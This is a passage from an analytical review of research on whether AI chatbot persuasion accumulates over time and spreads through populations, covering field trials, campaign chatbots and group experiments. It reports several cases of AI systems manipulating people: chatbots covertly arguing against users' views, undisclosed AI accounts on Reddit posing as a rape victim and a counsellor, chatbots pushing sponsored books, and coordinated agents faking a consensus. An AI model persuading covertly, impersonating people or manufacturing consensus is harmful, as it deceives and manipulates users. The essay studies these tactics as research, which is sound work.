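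Because this trial took weekly measurements, it offers better evidence than most on whether effects accumulate. The difference in preference appeared early and persisted, with no sign of the steady growth expected if each session added a permanent effect. Participants did feel increasingly understood by the AI, especially in the sycophantic group, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier sessions. Their mood and their certainty about their own views stayed flat or declined slightly.

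Ibrahim and colleagues found no detectable difference in certainty between people who had twelve sessions with a sycophantic AI and people who had twelve neutral ones. The effect on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong, was almost exactly zero. These results do not suggest that the effects of sycophancy accumulate, although the researchers cite an earlier study in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made political views more extreme. Their own conversations concerned friendships and habits, so political views could still behave differently. Three weeks is also short, and the researchers leave open whether the effects would grow or level off over months.

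They also write that small individual effects can accumulate into meaningful consequences across hundreds of millions of users. This differs from the accumulation in the model, because adding users increases the number of people affected but not the average effect on each person.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the month-long trial, in which 981 Americans talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers collaborated with OpenAI, which provided access to the conversation data. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

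The share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Every group used AI, so those overall changes could partly reflect other events that month. The comparison between topics is stronger evidence. Willingness to choose AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 among those who chose their own, but fell by 1.2 among those assigned non-personal topics. A month of non-personal conversations, such as asking for recipes and facts, apparently does little to make people more willing to confide in a chatbot.

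Dropout weakens even this comparison. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the researchers excluded many who missed daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives probably found it harder to keep discussing personal topics, which would make the remaining group look more favourable to AI than the original group.

Shi and colleagues asked about preferences only at the start and end of the month, so the whole change could have happened in the first few days. Their shorter experiments make this plausible. After a single five-minute conversation about an emotional experience, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The question differed from the one in the month-long trial, so the effect sizes are not comparable, but one short conversation was evidently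 enough to change people's stated preferences.

Greater reliance could affect each part of the model. People who turn to a chatbot more often have more conversations in which it could persuade them. If they also trust it more, each conversation may add more points. And if they discuss fewer things with friends, they may hear fewer objections, which would help a shift last. But in the three-week trial, the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, which is some evidence against this last effect.

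There is little evidence that a friendlier relationship makes people easier to persuade. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment on eating habits in which participants watched a second AI agent alongside them either be persuaded or resist. When the agent was persuaded, participants who had first had a warm-up chat changed their attitudes more than those who had not. When the agent resisted, the warm-up had no such effect, and those participants changed less than people who had no second agent. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues analysed the content of the conversations and linked larger drops in conspiracy belief to factual argument, not to rapport or appeals to empathy. A likeable chatbot may therefore get more chances to persuade people without being much more persuasive each time.

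### Growing resistance

People who talk to chatbots for years may also become warier of them. Researchers have not tracked whether this happens, but they have used warnings to make people warier.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Also telling participants the exact position the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

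"About half" is probably the upper end of what this evidence supports. That figure is an average of the percentage reductions for each topic and strategy. Averaged in points, the warning reduced attitude change by 2.1, compared with an average change of 8.4 without a warning, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, and neither is obviously the right one. However, the AI argued against most participants' initial views, so part of the 8.4 points is the usual drift of strong ratings towards the middle, which no warning would prevent. The reduction in actual persuasion would then be more than a quarter.

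Accusations of political bias have a similar effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with one of that party's leading politicians. This message cut persuasion by 28% (16% to 40%), and a milder version without the photograph cut it by 23%. The share of participants who completely abandoned the mistaken belief was 34.4% among those who saw no message and 22.1% among those who saw the stronger one.

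In the transcripts, participants who had seen the stronger message wrote more and argued back more, which may help explain their resistance, but they were no more dismissive of the AI. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again and trusted chatbots slightly less in general, but Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust. Warning people about what models can do may make them careful during a conversation, while telling them that the model belongs to the other side may also keep them from starting one.

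In *Just the Facts*, warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its debunking of conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand suggest that factual beliefs may respond differently from political attitudes. The wording could also matter, because telling people that an AI wants to persuade them is less alarming than telling them it may manipulate them. Costello and colleagues could also easily have missed a 28% reduction, because they had planned their groups to be large enough to detect a halving of the effect, and only 132 people saw the warning.

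In the constant-fading version of the model, cutting e by 28%, from 10 points to 7.2, would lower the ceiling from 16.7 to 12. Halving e would lower the ceiling to 8.3. If part of each effect is permanent, however, the same cuts would only slow the growth. With e halved, the permanent part would still rise by 0.7 points a month, taking twice as long to reach any given level.

Resistance can stop accumulation altogether only if it grows with exposure. Suppose each conversation is only 80% as effective as the one before, because the arguments are familiar or the listener has become suspicious. With 14% of each effect permanent, the total shift would peak at about 12 points after the second conversation and then fall towards a limit of 1.4 ÷ 0.2 = 7 points. The long-run total therefore depends as much on how e changes from one conversation to the next as on how much of each effect lasts. The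 warning experiments don't show how e changes, because each participant had only one conversation, minutes after reading the warning. People may also get used to warnings, so a notice that halves persuasion on first reading could have little effect after appearing at the bottom of every chat for a year.

Resistance also affects who keeps talking to a chatbot. People who decide it is biased can stop using it, while those who trust it keep going, so over time the most exposed people would be the ones who resist least. A randomized experiment that gives everyone the same number of sessions would miss this, and could underestimate the effect on heavy users while overestimating it for everyone else.

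## How often people meet AI persuasion outside experiments

In the model of repeated exposure, people have a persuasive conversation with an AI every month. Experimenters pay people to have these conversations, but a campaign or a chatbot's developer has to find willing listeners or slip its arguments into conversations about something else. Covert persuasion barely changed people's views in the best field test of it so far, posted in November 2026.

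### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla registered the experiment's plan in advance and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, this chatbot argued against the user's view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI argued openly.

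Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from a single open conversation. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because they assign people to overtly persuasive conversations and a real chatbot cannot force anyone into one.

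The covert effect depends on how many people heard the arguments and how far the arguments moved them:

average effect = share of users who hear the arguments × average effect on those users

If covert arguments moved people as much as the open conversation did, an average of 0.034 would mean that only about 9% of participants heard any. If every participant heard some, the covert arguments were only about a tenth as persuasive. A developer who wanted more influence could make the chatbot raise the subject more often in the first case, but this would help much less in the second, because a brief argument in a conversation about something else would persuade much less than a long exchange on the subject. Either way, the measured average reflects both how many participants heard covert arguments and how persuasive those arguments were, so it is a fair estimate of this chatbot's effect on opinion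 about this policy.

Fading could explain part of the gap, since any arguments from the early weeks had time to wear off, but it probably can't explain most of the gap. If the open conversation's effect fell to 40% of its initial size within a month, as in the *Levers* experiments, it would still be 0.14 standard deviations, or four times the covert effect.

An experiment with about a thousand people in each group would usually have a margin of error of 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. The true covert effect could therefore be as low as zero or as high as about three times the estimate. Even the higher figure would be less than a third of the effect of one open conversation.

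An effect of this size could still matter if the developer of a popular chatbot produced it. One percentage point among 100 million users is a million people. That figure is probably too high for a chatbot that argues for the same side with every user, because Kalla's chatbot always argued against the user's own view, and people who already agree with a position can't move as far towards it. But the developer would pay almost nothing extra for each user, and wouldn't have to persuade anyone to start a conversation.

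The experiment covered one economic policy over eight weeks. Other subjects come up more often in ordinary chatbot use, and a question about a child's vaccinations or a war gives a chatbot an opening to persuade. Kalla's chatbot also tried to persuade users only when the policy came up. A less scrupulous developer could have a chatbot steer conversations towards its subject, though users might notice.

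Using an unfamiliar chatbot for eight weeks also differs from using a trusted one for years. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided attachments to them. The evidence on reliance and rapport described above only partly supports this, and nobody has tested covert political persuasion on people who treat a chatbot as a close companion. The experiment is also weak evidence about people who ask a chatbot for political advice, because they raise the subject themselves.

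### The cost of getting someone to listen

Chen and colleagues built their framework around Zaller's two steps, in which a voter receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. In their first survey experiment, with 5,198 participants, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher were equally persuasive once people received the message. Each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points a month later. The researchers then estimated what it would cost to get voters to receive the message.

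To find people to talk to the chatbot, they placed advertisements on Meta's platforms, placed others that offered $1 for a conversation, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific. The model cost about 5 cents per conversation. If the lasting effect is 5 percentage points, one more person supports the policy for every 20 conversations, so the cost per persuaded person is 20 times the cost per conversation.

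| Way of finding people | Advertising and payments | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisements, no payment | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisements, $1 payment | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | – | – | $2.39 | $48 |

For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuasion through YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. Campaign practitioners told them that 1,000 views cost about $50. But people pay less attention to a real advertisement than to one in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 academics and practitioners what percentage of the survey effect would remain in practice. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. This reduced the survey's 5-point effect to 0.05 points, or one persuaded person per 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

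On these figures, persuading a person with a chatbot costs between half and three quarters as much as with an advertisement. The comparison favors the chatbot, though, because the researchers cut the advertisement's effect by 99% and did not reduce the chatbot's. If the advertisement kept 14% of its effect, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7 per persuaded person, far less than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and add that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific did. Which method is cheaper therefore depends mainly on how much of each effect remains outside a survey, and no one has measured that for the chatbot.

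The researchers also describe the result as a cost per vote, although they measured support for a policy. Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to shift, so a real vote would probably cost more. Newer models would lower the estimate. If the immediate effect rose from 13 points to the 20 points that Chen, Kalla and Le later found on the same issue, and the lasting effect rose in proportion, the chatbot's cost would fall by about a third.

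Reaching enough people is a bigger obstacle than price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. Those people could decide a very close election if enough of them lived in the right places, but they are only 0.04% of the audience. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that recruited all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. A month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 on the 1% assumption, or about 290,000 on the 14% assumption.

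*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a similar argument about digital content in general. A message's total effect is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each person. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A message of average persuasiveness that reaches a huge audience therefore usually has more influence than a highly persuasive one that reaches a typical audience.

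The AI that competed against professional canvassers was less than twice as persuasive as they were, so a campaign could match the AI's total effect by having canvassers reach twice as many people. An audience can also easily grow a hundredfold, from a thousand people to a hundred thousand, while the AI's effect on each person cannot grow that much on a 100-point scale.

This argument fits advertisements better than chatbots, because a second of video and a 14-minute conversation each count as one exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that conversations as long as those in their experiments are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. General-purpose chatbots already have a huge audience, but their users rarely give sustained attention to a particular political subject. An operator who wants to persuade them has to choose between an open conversation that few people will join and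 hidden arguments that have little effect on the people who encounter them.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns tried open-ended AI conversations with voters in 2026, mostly by text message. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes how one vendor, Convos, does this. The campaign supplies the candidate's biography, policies and events. An AI agent then sends voters a short "starter text" and converses with anyone who replies. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Deseret News (2026) that voters could text the same number again at any time during the rest of the campaign.

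Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for a House seat in heavily Republican West Virginia, was among the candidates who used such a chatbot. He told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI", but saw the texts as another way to make voters feel heard. The agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some try to change voters' minds, and they also record what voters care about. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that campaigns use this information to shape later messages. Some people in the political texting industry told NPR that the technology would revolutionise campaigning, while others said that political texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve.

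Most consultants had not gone this far. AAPC (2026), the trade association of American political consultants, surveyed its members and found that they still used AI mostly for internal work, such as drafting proposals and summarising research. Exposure to campaign chatbots was therefore low in 2026 partly because few campaigns offered them, which could change quickly in the next election.

The few published figures suggest that demand was low too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites the CBS report's figures for one campaign, in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

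Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and gets the same reply rate. If each of the 1,700 people who reply moves by 10 points, as in a typical survey experiment, and 40% of the shift remains after a month, then:

average shift across the targeted group = 0.017 × 10 × 0.4 ≈ 0.07 points

This may overstate the effect, because many replies will be a single line. If the 10% to 20% who stay for an hour move by the full 10 points and nobody else moves, the average shift after a month is about 0.01 points.

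Sending a new round of texts every month would add only a little to the effect. If the reply rate and the rate of fading stayed constant, the average shift across the group would never exceed about 0.28 points (0.17 ÷ 0.6), even when measured just after a round. This limit applies whether the same people or different people reply each time. For a large effect, a campaign would need a much higher reply rate, or a large part of each shift would have to be permanent.

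People who reply to a campaign's text are also probably atypical. Many will already support the candidate, and some will reply only to complain. In the petition experiments, signing rose most among supporters, so campaign chatbots may be more useful for gathering donations and volunteers than for converting opponents. An average attitude shift of 0.07 points would not reflect that benefit.

Voters may also object to the outreach itself. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) report that people in the United States and Britain evaluated campaign outreach less favorably when it tried to persuade and when it used AI. Survey experiments on attitude change miss this reaction because participants agree to take part before they know who will be talking to them.

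Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the first text. That label alone may do little to reduce a campaign's persuasive effect once a conversation has begun. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot was equally persuasive when it claimed to be human and when it said it was an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British participants, run in July 2026, that separated two kinds of disclosure. A label modelled on the European Union's design for AI-generated content changed the chatbot's effect by less than 3.7 points in either direction, the limit the researchers had set in advance for calling the effects equivalent. Disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade made it less persuasive.

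A limit of 3.7 points is wide compared with effects of about 10 points, so the label could still have had a modest effect in either direction. But the result for intent is directly relevant to campaign chatbots, because the purpose of a text sent on behalf of a candidate is obvious. The 10 points in the calculation above come mostly from experiments that didn't tell participants about the intent to persuade, which is another reason to treat 0.07 as an optimistic figure for the campaign.

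### What election results can reveal

Tadepalli uses the midterms to argue that superhuman persuasion in experiments has not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republican groups. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, voters should have swung late to the Republicans, and the polls should have partly missed the swing. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, and the Democrats won.

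Simon had made a more general version of the sceptical case two months earlier, arguing that making a persuasive argument is now the easy part, getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. David Rand, who helped run several of the experiments that found large effects, agrees that getting attention is difficult. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), he points out that chatbots can only persuade people who engage with them, which he calls a high bar.

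Tadepalli explains the gap similarly. People in experiments volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, and those who sign up may not hold their beliefs very strongly. None of this is true of a voter who gets an unwanted text. Few people replied in the field, which supports the point about attention. The point about strength of beliefs has weaker support, because AI also had some effect on people with firm views in the American election experiment.

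Election results are poor evidence about the size of the effect, however. A shift of 0.07 points, or even half a point, would be too small to detect when the polls are off by four. If AI messages had moved the vote half a point towards the Republicans, the polls would have missed by four and a half points without them, and nobody could tell from the totals whether this had happened. The polls would also have included the effect of any advertisement that voters saw before the pollsters called, so the final error could reveal only what happened in the last days.

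Democrats such as Parsi used chatbots, while Republican groups bought most of the AI-generated advertisements, so if both worked, their effects would have partly cancelled out in any total. The spending figures are also for advertisements that AI helped to produce, which voters watch like any other. The large effects in experiments come from conversations, so a failed advertisement is little evidence about them.

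The midterm results are evidence against a very large effect in one direction. In Canada, single conversations shifted stated votes by 8 to 10 percentage points. If AI had moved the whole American electorate towards the Republicans by that much, some even larger force would have had to offset it. No one who knew the reply rates would expect an effect that large, so the midterms mainly confirm that campaigns did not reach enough people to produce one.

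Tadepalli's other evidence comes from foreign influence operations. In 2024 OpenAI reported on five operations that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. They failed to find an audience, and many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But they relied on much weaker models than those of 2026, and OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones.

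At least one covert effort did reach an audience. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the accounts changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users. They did so partly by posing in different threads as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the experiment after a public outcry. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed the accounts' persuasive tactics.

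Here AI tried to persuade people on a real forum who thought they were talking to other people. But the forum exists for arguments, so its users had already agreed to receive them. The episode suggests that AI can do well wherever people come to debate, but it doesn't show that AI can engage people who aren't looking for a debate.

Linch weighs the same mixture of evidence and estimates that AI is more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional. This estimate is much lower than the experiments with debaters and canvassers suggest, largely because Linch counts getting attention and building relationships as part of persuasion. The experiments measure how well an AI argues once someone is listening, so Linch and Hackenburg's team disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

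### People who ask a chatbot for advice

A person who asks a chatbot how to vote is already listening, so the chatbot doesn't face the inattention that made most campaign texts fail. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and colleagues on a chatbot built to give voting advice. The researchers invited nearly 2,900 people under 35 with no party affiliation to discuss their priorities with it and learn where the parties stood. They found large effects on political knowledge. The experiments show that such advice can inform people who take it, but not how many would seek it out without an invitation.

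The clearest evidence that covert influence can work on people who ask for help comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling participants. When the chatbot tried to persuade people, it nearly tripled the rate at which they chose a sponsored book.

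The setting helps explain why this differs so sharply from the tiny effect of covert persuasion in Kalla's experiment. The subject came up in every conversation, because participants had come to choose a book. Few of them are likely to have had firm opinions about the books on offer, and they chose straight away, so the effect had no time to fade. A voter who asks a chatbot about an obscure local ballot measure the night before an election is in a similar position, unlike one who asks about a famous presidential candidate in July.

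Campaigns have noticed that voters ask chatbots about politics. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study that examined the sources behind chatbots' political answers. The study recommended that campaigns influence those answers by stating their candidates' positions more clearly online and using their websites to inform voters as well as to raise money. It also found that the chatbots often cited YouTube clips of old interviews. A campaign that follows this advice can reach voters through a chatbot it does not control, without the voter or the chatbot's developer knowing.

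### Chatbots that have no instruction to persuade

A chatbot can also influence people when nobody intends it to. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for designing chatbots with more varied viewpoints, notes that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average. It warns that small nudges, such as a selective choice of facts or a built-in assumption, can compound into significant influence. The lean is well documented, but the compounding is a plausible prediction that still needs to be measured over time.

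There is reasonable evidence for the first step, that a model can change people's views without being told to. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that a model simply providing facts, with no aim to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one told to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Hidden persuaders* and *How AI chatbots shape political attitudes when they are not prompted to persuade* as evidence that ordinary conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift people's political views.

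If facts alone can persuade, a model's influence depends on which facts it selects. A chatbot asked about the minimum wage might cite three studies that found job losses and one that found higher incomes. Even if everything it says is true and it isn't trying to persuade, its answer may leave most readers more sceptical of the minimum wage than a balanced one would. Some of this influence is desirable. Few people would want a model to stop correcting false beliefs about vaccines, even though doing so shifts opinion in one direction.

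*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested a case between deliberate argument and accidental slant. Participants discussed defence spending with chatbots that framed the subject in terms of particular values, without being told about the framing. A chatbot that favoured higher spending increased support for it when it stressed economic stability and national strength, with the largest shifts among moderate and slightly conservative participants. Liberal participants more often resisted, and some people whose values did not match the frame moved in the opposite direction. A model with a consistent slant could therefore persuade some users and push others the opposite way, making the average shift smaller than the shift in either group.

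In Kalla's experiment, a chatbot that deliberately argued against people's views for eight weeks shifted them by only 0.034 standard deviations. It is a sensible guess that a chatbot that merely leans one way would shift views on a single subject even less over a couple of months. But the comparison group used an unmodified chatbot, and any influence from that chatbot's own leaning was probably present in both groups, so the comparison would remove it. To measure that influence, researchers would have to compare users of that chatbot with people who used none, or used one that leaned differently.

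A leaning also applies to thousands of subjects at once and lasts until the developer changes it. Suppose it moves the average user's view on some issue by 0.1 points a month. If 40% of any accumulated shift survives each month, the total levels off at about 0.17 points. If 14% of each month's effect is permanent and the rest fades at that same rate, the total reaches about 1 point after five years and 1.8 after ten.

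## Whether influence spreads between people or cancels out

The last premise of the argument from experiments to population-level influence is that shifts in opinion spread from person to person or go in the same direction. Field experiments on political messages show that people pass influence on, though sometimes in the opposite direction from what the sender wanted. Researchers have hardly begun to measure this for AI persuasion. A common direction could matter more than social spread, because a small shift shared by all of a model's users changes average opinion, while much larger individual shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

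### Direct, spillover and total effects

Standard persuasion experiments assume that a participant's answers depend only on which conversation that participant had. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. For example, if members of the control group hear the arguments second-hand, the group is no longer a fair comparison. Without the assumption, a person's rating could also depend on which other people talked to the AI. With 20 other people, there are more than a million such combinations, each with its own possible rating.

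Suppose Ada, Ben, Cara and Dev all rate their support for a road toll at 40. Ada is friends with Ben and Cara, and Dev knows only Cara. Only Ada talks to a chatbot, which argues for the toll, and her rating rises to 50. The direct effect is how much the conversation changes Ada's own view, measured after her friends have also influenced her. Spillover is how much it changes the views of the other three. The total effect is the sum or average of all four changes.

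| What happens next | Ada | Ben | Cara | Dev | Average of the four | Ada minus the average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody discusses the toll | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Ada persuades Ben and Cara a little | +10 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| Ada and the two friends move towards each other | +6 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Ben and Cara talk Ada most of the way back | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
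| Ada's enthusiasm puts Ben and Cara off | +10 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 1.5 | 11.3 |

The last column shows the effect a researcher would report after using the other three as a control group. That estimate is highest when Ada's friends turn against the toll, even though the chatbot's total effect is then less than half of what it is when Ada persuades them. Spillover doesn't automatically raise the total, because when friends simply move towards each other, Ada loses what Ben and Cara gain. The total rises only if persuaded people move their friends more than their friends move them back.

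Recontact surveys measure how participants' views change, but not how their friends' views change in response. Participants go home to their families and friends, so the 14% of the AI's effect that remained after ten months already accounts for any pull in the other direction. The surveys also recruit people who don't know each other, and whose friends have mostly had no such conversation. If all four people in the example had talked to the chatbot and moved to 50, nobody would have been left at 40 to talk Ada back, and the average would have risen by 10 points instead of 1. An effect could therefore last longer when a whole circle of friends uses the same chatbot than it does in experiments on isolated individuals.

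### Field experiments on political messages

There is good evidence that influence on whether people vote passes from one person to another. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated an experiment in which Facebook encouraged users to vote. During the 2012 American presidential election the message again raised turnout, and it also affected the friends of people who saw it. *All in the family* reports a British experiment in which a campaign contacted one member of a household and researchers checked whether the others voted. The effect on the others was larger in households whose members supported different parties, and larger still when the message was more partisan. This pattern suggests that people argued about the message at home, because disagreement should not have strengthened the effect if they had merely copied each other's behaviour.

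Attitudes are harder to track through a network than turnout, which appears in public records. Larson and Lewis (2024) tracked them in four villages in north-western Uganda, a region that hosts over a million refugees. They gave some households an exercise in taking a refugee's perspective and surveyed every household again about two weeks later. Attitudes to refugees warmed in the short term in all four villages. The effect then spread through social ties to households that had not done the exercise, but it could be positive or negative depending on which household it came from. Informal conversations after the exercise also changed people's attitudes, so Larson and Lewis consider this "social processing" part of what determines whether an effect lasts.

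In Argentina, spillover between voters reversed the effect of a campaign against Javier Milei, an outsider candidate. Egorov, Guriev and colleagues studied the campaign in *Political Information and Network Effects*, using election results from units smaller than a precinct. Voters whom the campaign reached directly supported Milei less, as intended, but other voters in the same precincts supported him more, and the net effect was in his favour. A preregistered replication found the same opposite effects. The researchers suggest that most recipients believed the campaign, but the minority who disbelieved it were keener to discuss it and won their neighbours over to Milei. Comparing contacted and uncontacted voters within a precinct would have made the campaign look very successful.

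A campaign chatbot could fail in the same way. An experiment that finds an average shift of 10 points doesn't show whether the people it persuaded or the people it annoyed will talk more afterwards. Voters already object to AI outreach that tries to persuade them, so the people it annoys have a complaint to share.

### What people pass on after talking to an AI

Nobody has traced an AI conversation's effect through a real friendship network, but one experiment measured what participants would tell others. In the last of their studies on promoting and debunking conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about a theory they were unsure of and rate how likely they were to share it. Participants did this before and after talking to one of four AI models. A panel of five models, which the researchers checked against human judgement, scored whether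 each post argued for or against the theory.

After a debunking conversation, the share of people ready to publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share ready to publish one against it rose by 22.2. Conversations meant to promote the theory had much less effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised the share ready to post in favour by 8.8 and 8.5 points, both just short of statistical significance, and Gemini 3 Pro made no clear difference. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and it lowered the share by 20.8 points. When the researchers counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, debunking still shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did.

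Promotion and debunking moved beliefs about equally, so belief change doesn't explain this difference. Debunking even improved the posts of people whose own belief had not moved towards the AI's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. In the earlier example, a chatbot might move Ada 10 points towards a conspiracy theory but not move Ben at all, because Ada would be embarrassed to mention it to him. The researchers conclude that debunking could keep its advantage over promotion even if bots on both sides were competing.

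Mock posts are not enough to support that conclusion. The researchers never published the posts because some promoted falsehoods, and research on sharing intentions suggests only that these intentions are an informative guide to real behaviour. Participants writing for researchers may also be more cautious than people in a private group chat where everyone already distrusts the government. The sample also did not include committed believers, who presumably do much of the posting.

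### Groups with AI members

AI can also influence people by imitating the group around them. If someone's opinion depends partly on what others seem to think, several AI voices that agree could pressure them the way a social circle would, without persuading anyone in that circle.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, placed 127 British and American participants in group chats with three GPT-4o agents. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 and then discussed it for four rounds, once for a factual statement and once for a value judgement such as a policy preference. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. In a third, two agents started as supporters and switched sides one after the other.

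On factual statements, a united majority produced the fastest and largest changes of opinion. These changes were roughly 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations larger than in the version with gradual switching. A lone dissenter produced the smallest and slowest changes. On value judgements, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Political disputes involve both facts and values, so a false consensus might change people's beliefs about crime rates more than their views on what to do about them.

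A united majority also supplies more opposing arguments than a lone dissenter, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of more speakers from the effect of more arguments. According to the university's own account, NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups*, an experiment at the National University of Singapore separated the two by having AI agents present the same arguments whatever the size of the group. Participants who talked with several agents felt more social pressure and shifted further towards the agents' view. Too much pressure made some people resist, and younger participants were more easily swayed.

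Some participants in the other group experiments also resisted persuasion. In Lee and Lee's experiment, some inferred from repetitive or scripted replies that the agents were coordinating, and held their original view more firmly. *Automated influencers* (2026) reports experiments on environmental attitudes with 718 people in groups of five and 633 in pairs. Knowing that a bot was present increased reactance and often reinforced existing attitudes. Bots shifted attitudes more in pairs than in groups, especially when they began by agreeing and built up gradually. A campaign that uses many bots saying the same thing may therefore be less effective than one that uses a few bots that build up gradually.

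The effect may also depend on what share of the group is artificial. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), 127 people recruited at Chinese universities tried to agree with partners on descriptions of abstract shapes, while the researchers varied the share of AI agents from none to three quarters. The numbers of people at each level (24, 21, 16, 12 and 6) are consistent with a single 24-member network per level, in which case any difference between levels could easily come from the particular groups rather than the share of AI agents. People also have less at stake in naming a shape than in a political opinion.

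An AI member might instead change whom people listen to. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) had 1,265 people rate political statements as true or false on a five-point scale, read three responses from others, and rate the statements again. For some participants, one of the three responses came from a bot that had the correct answer and tailored its message to the reader. Their beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 in the group that read only human responses. The difference equals about 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale and came from a short message, without any conversation.

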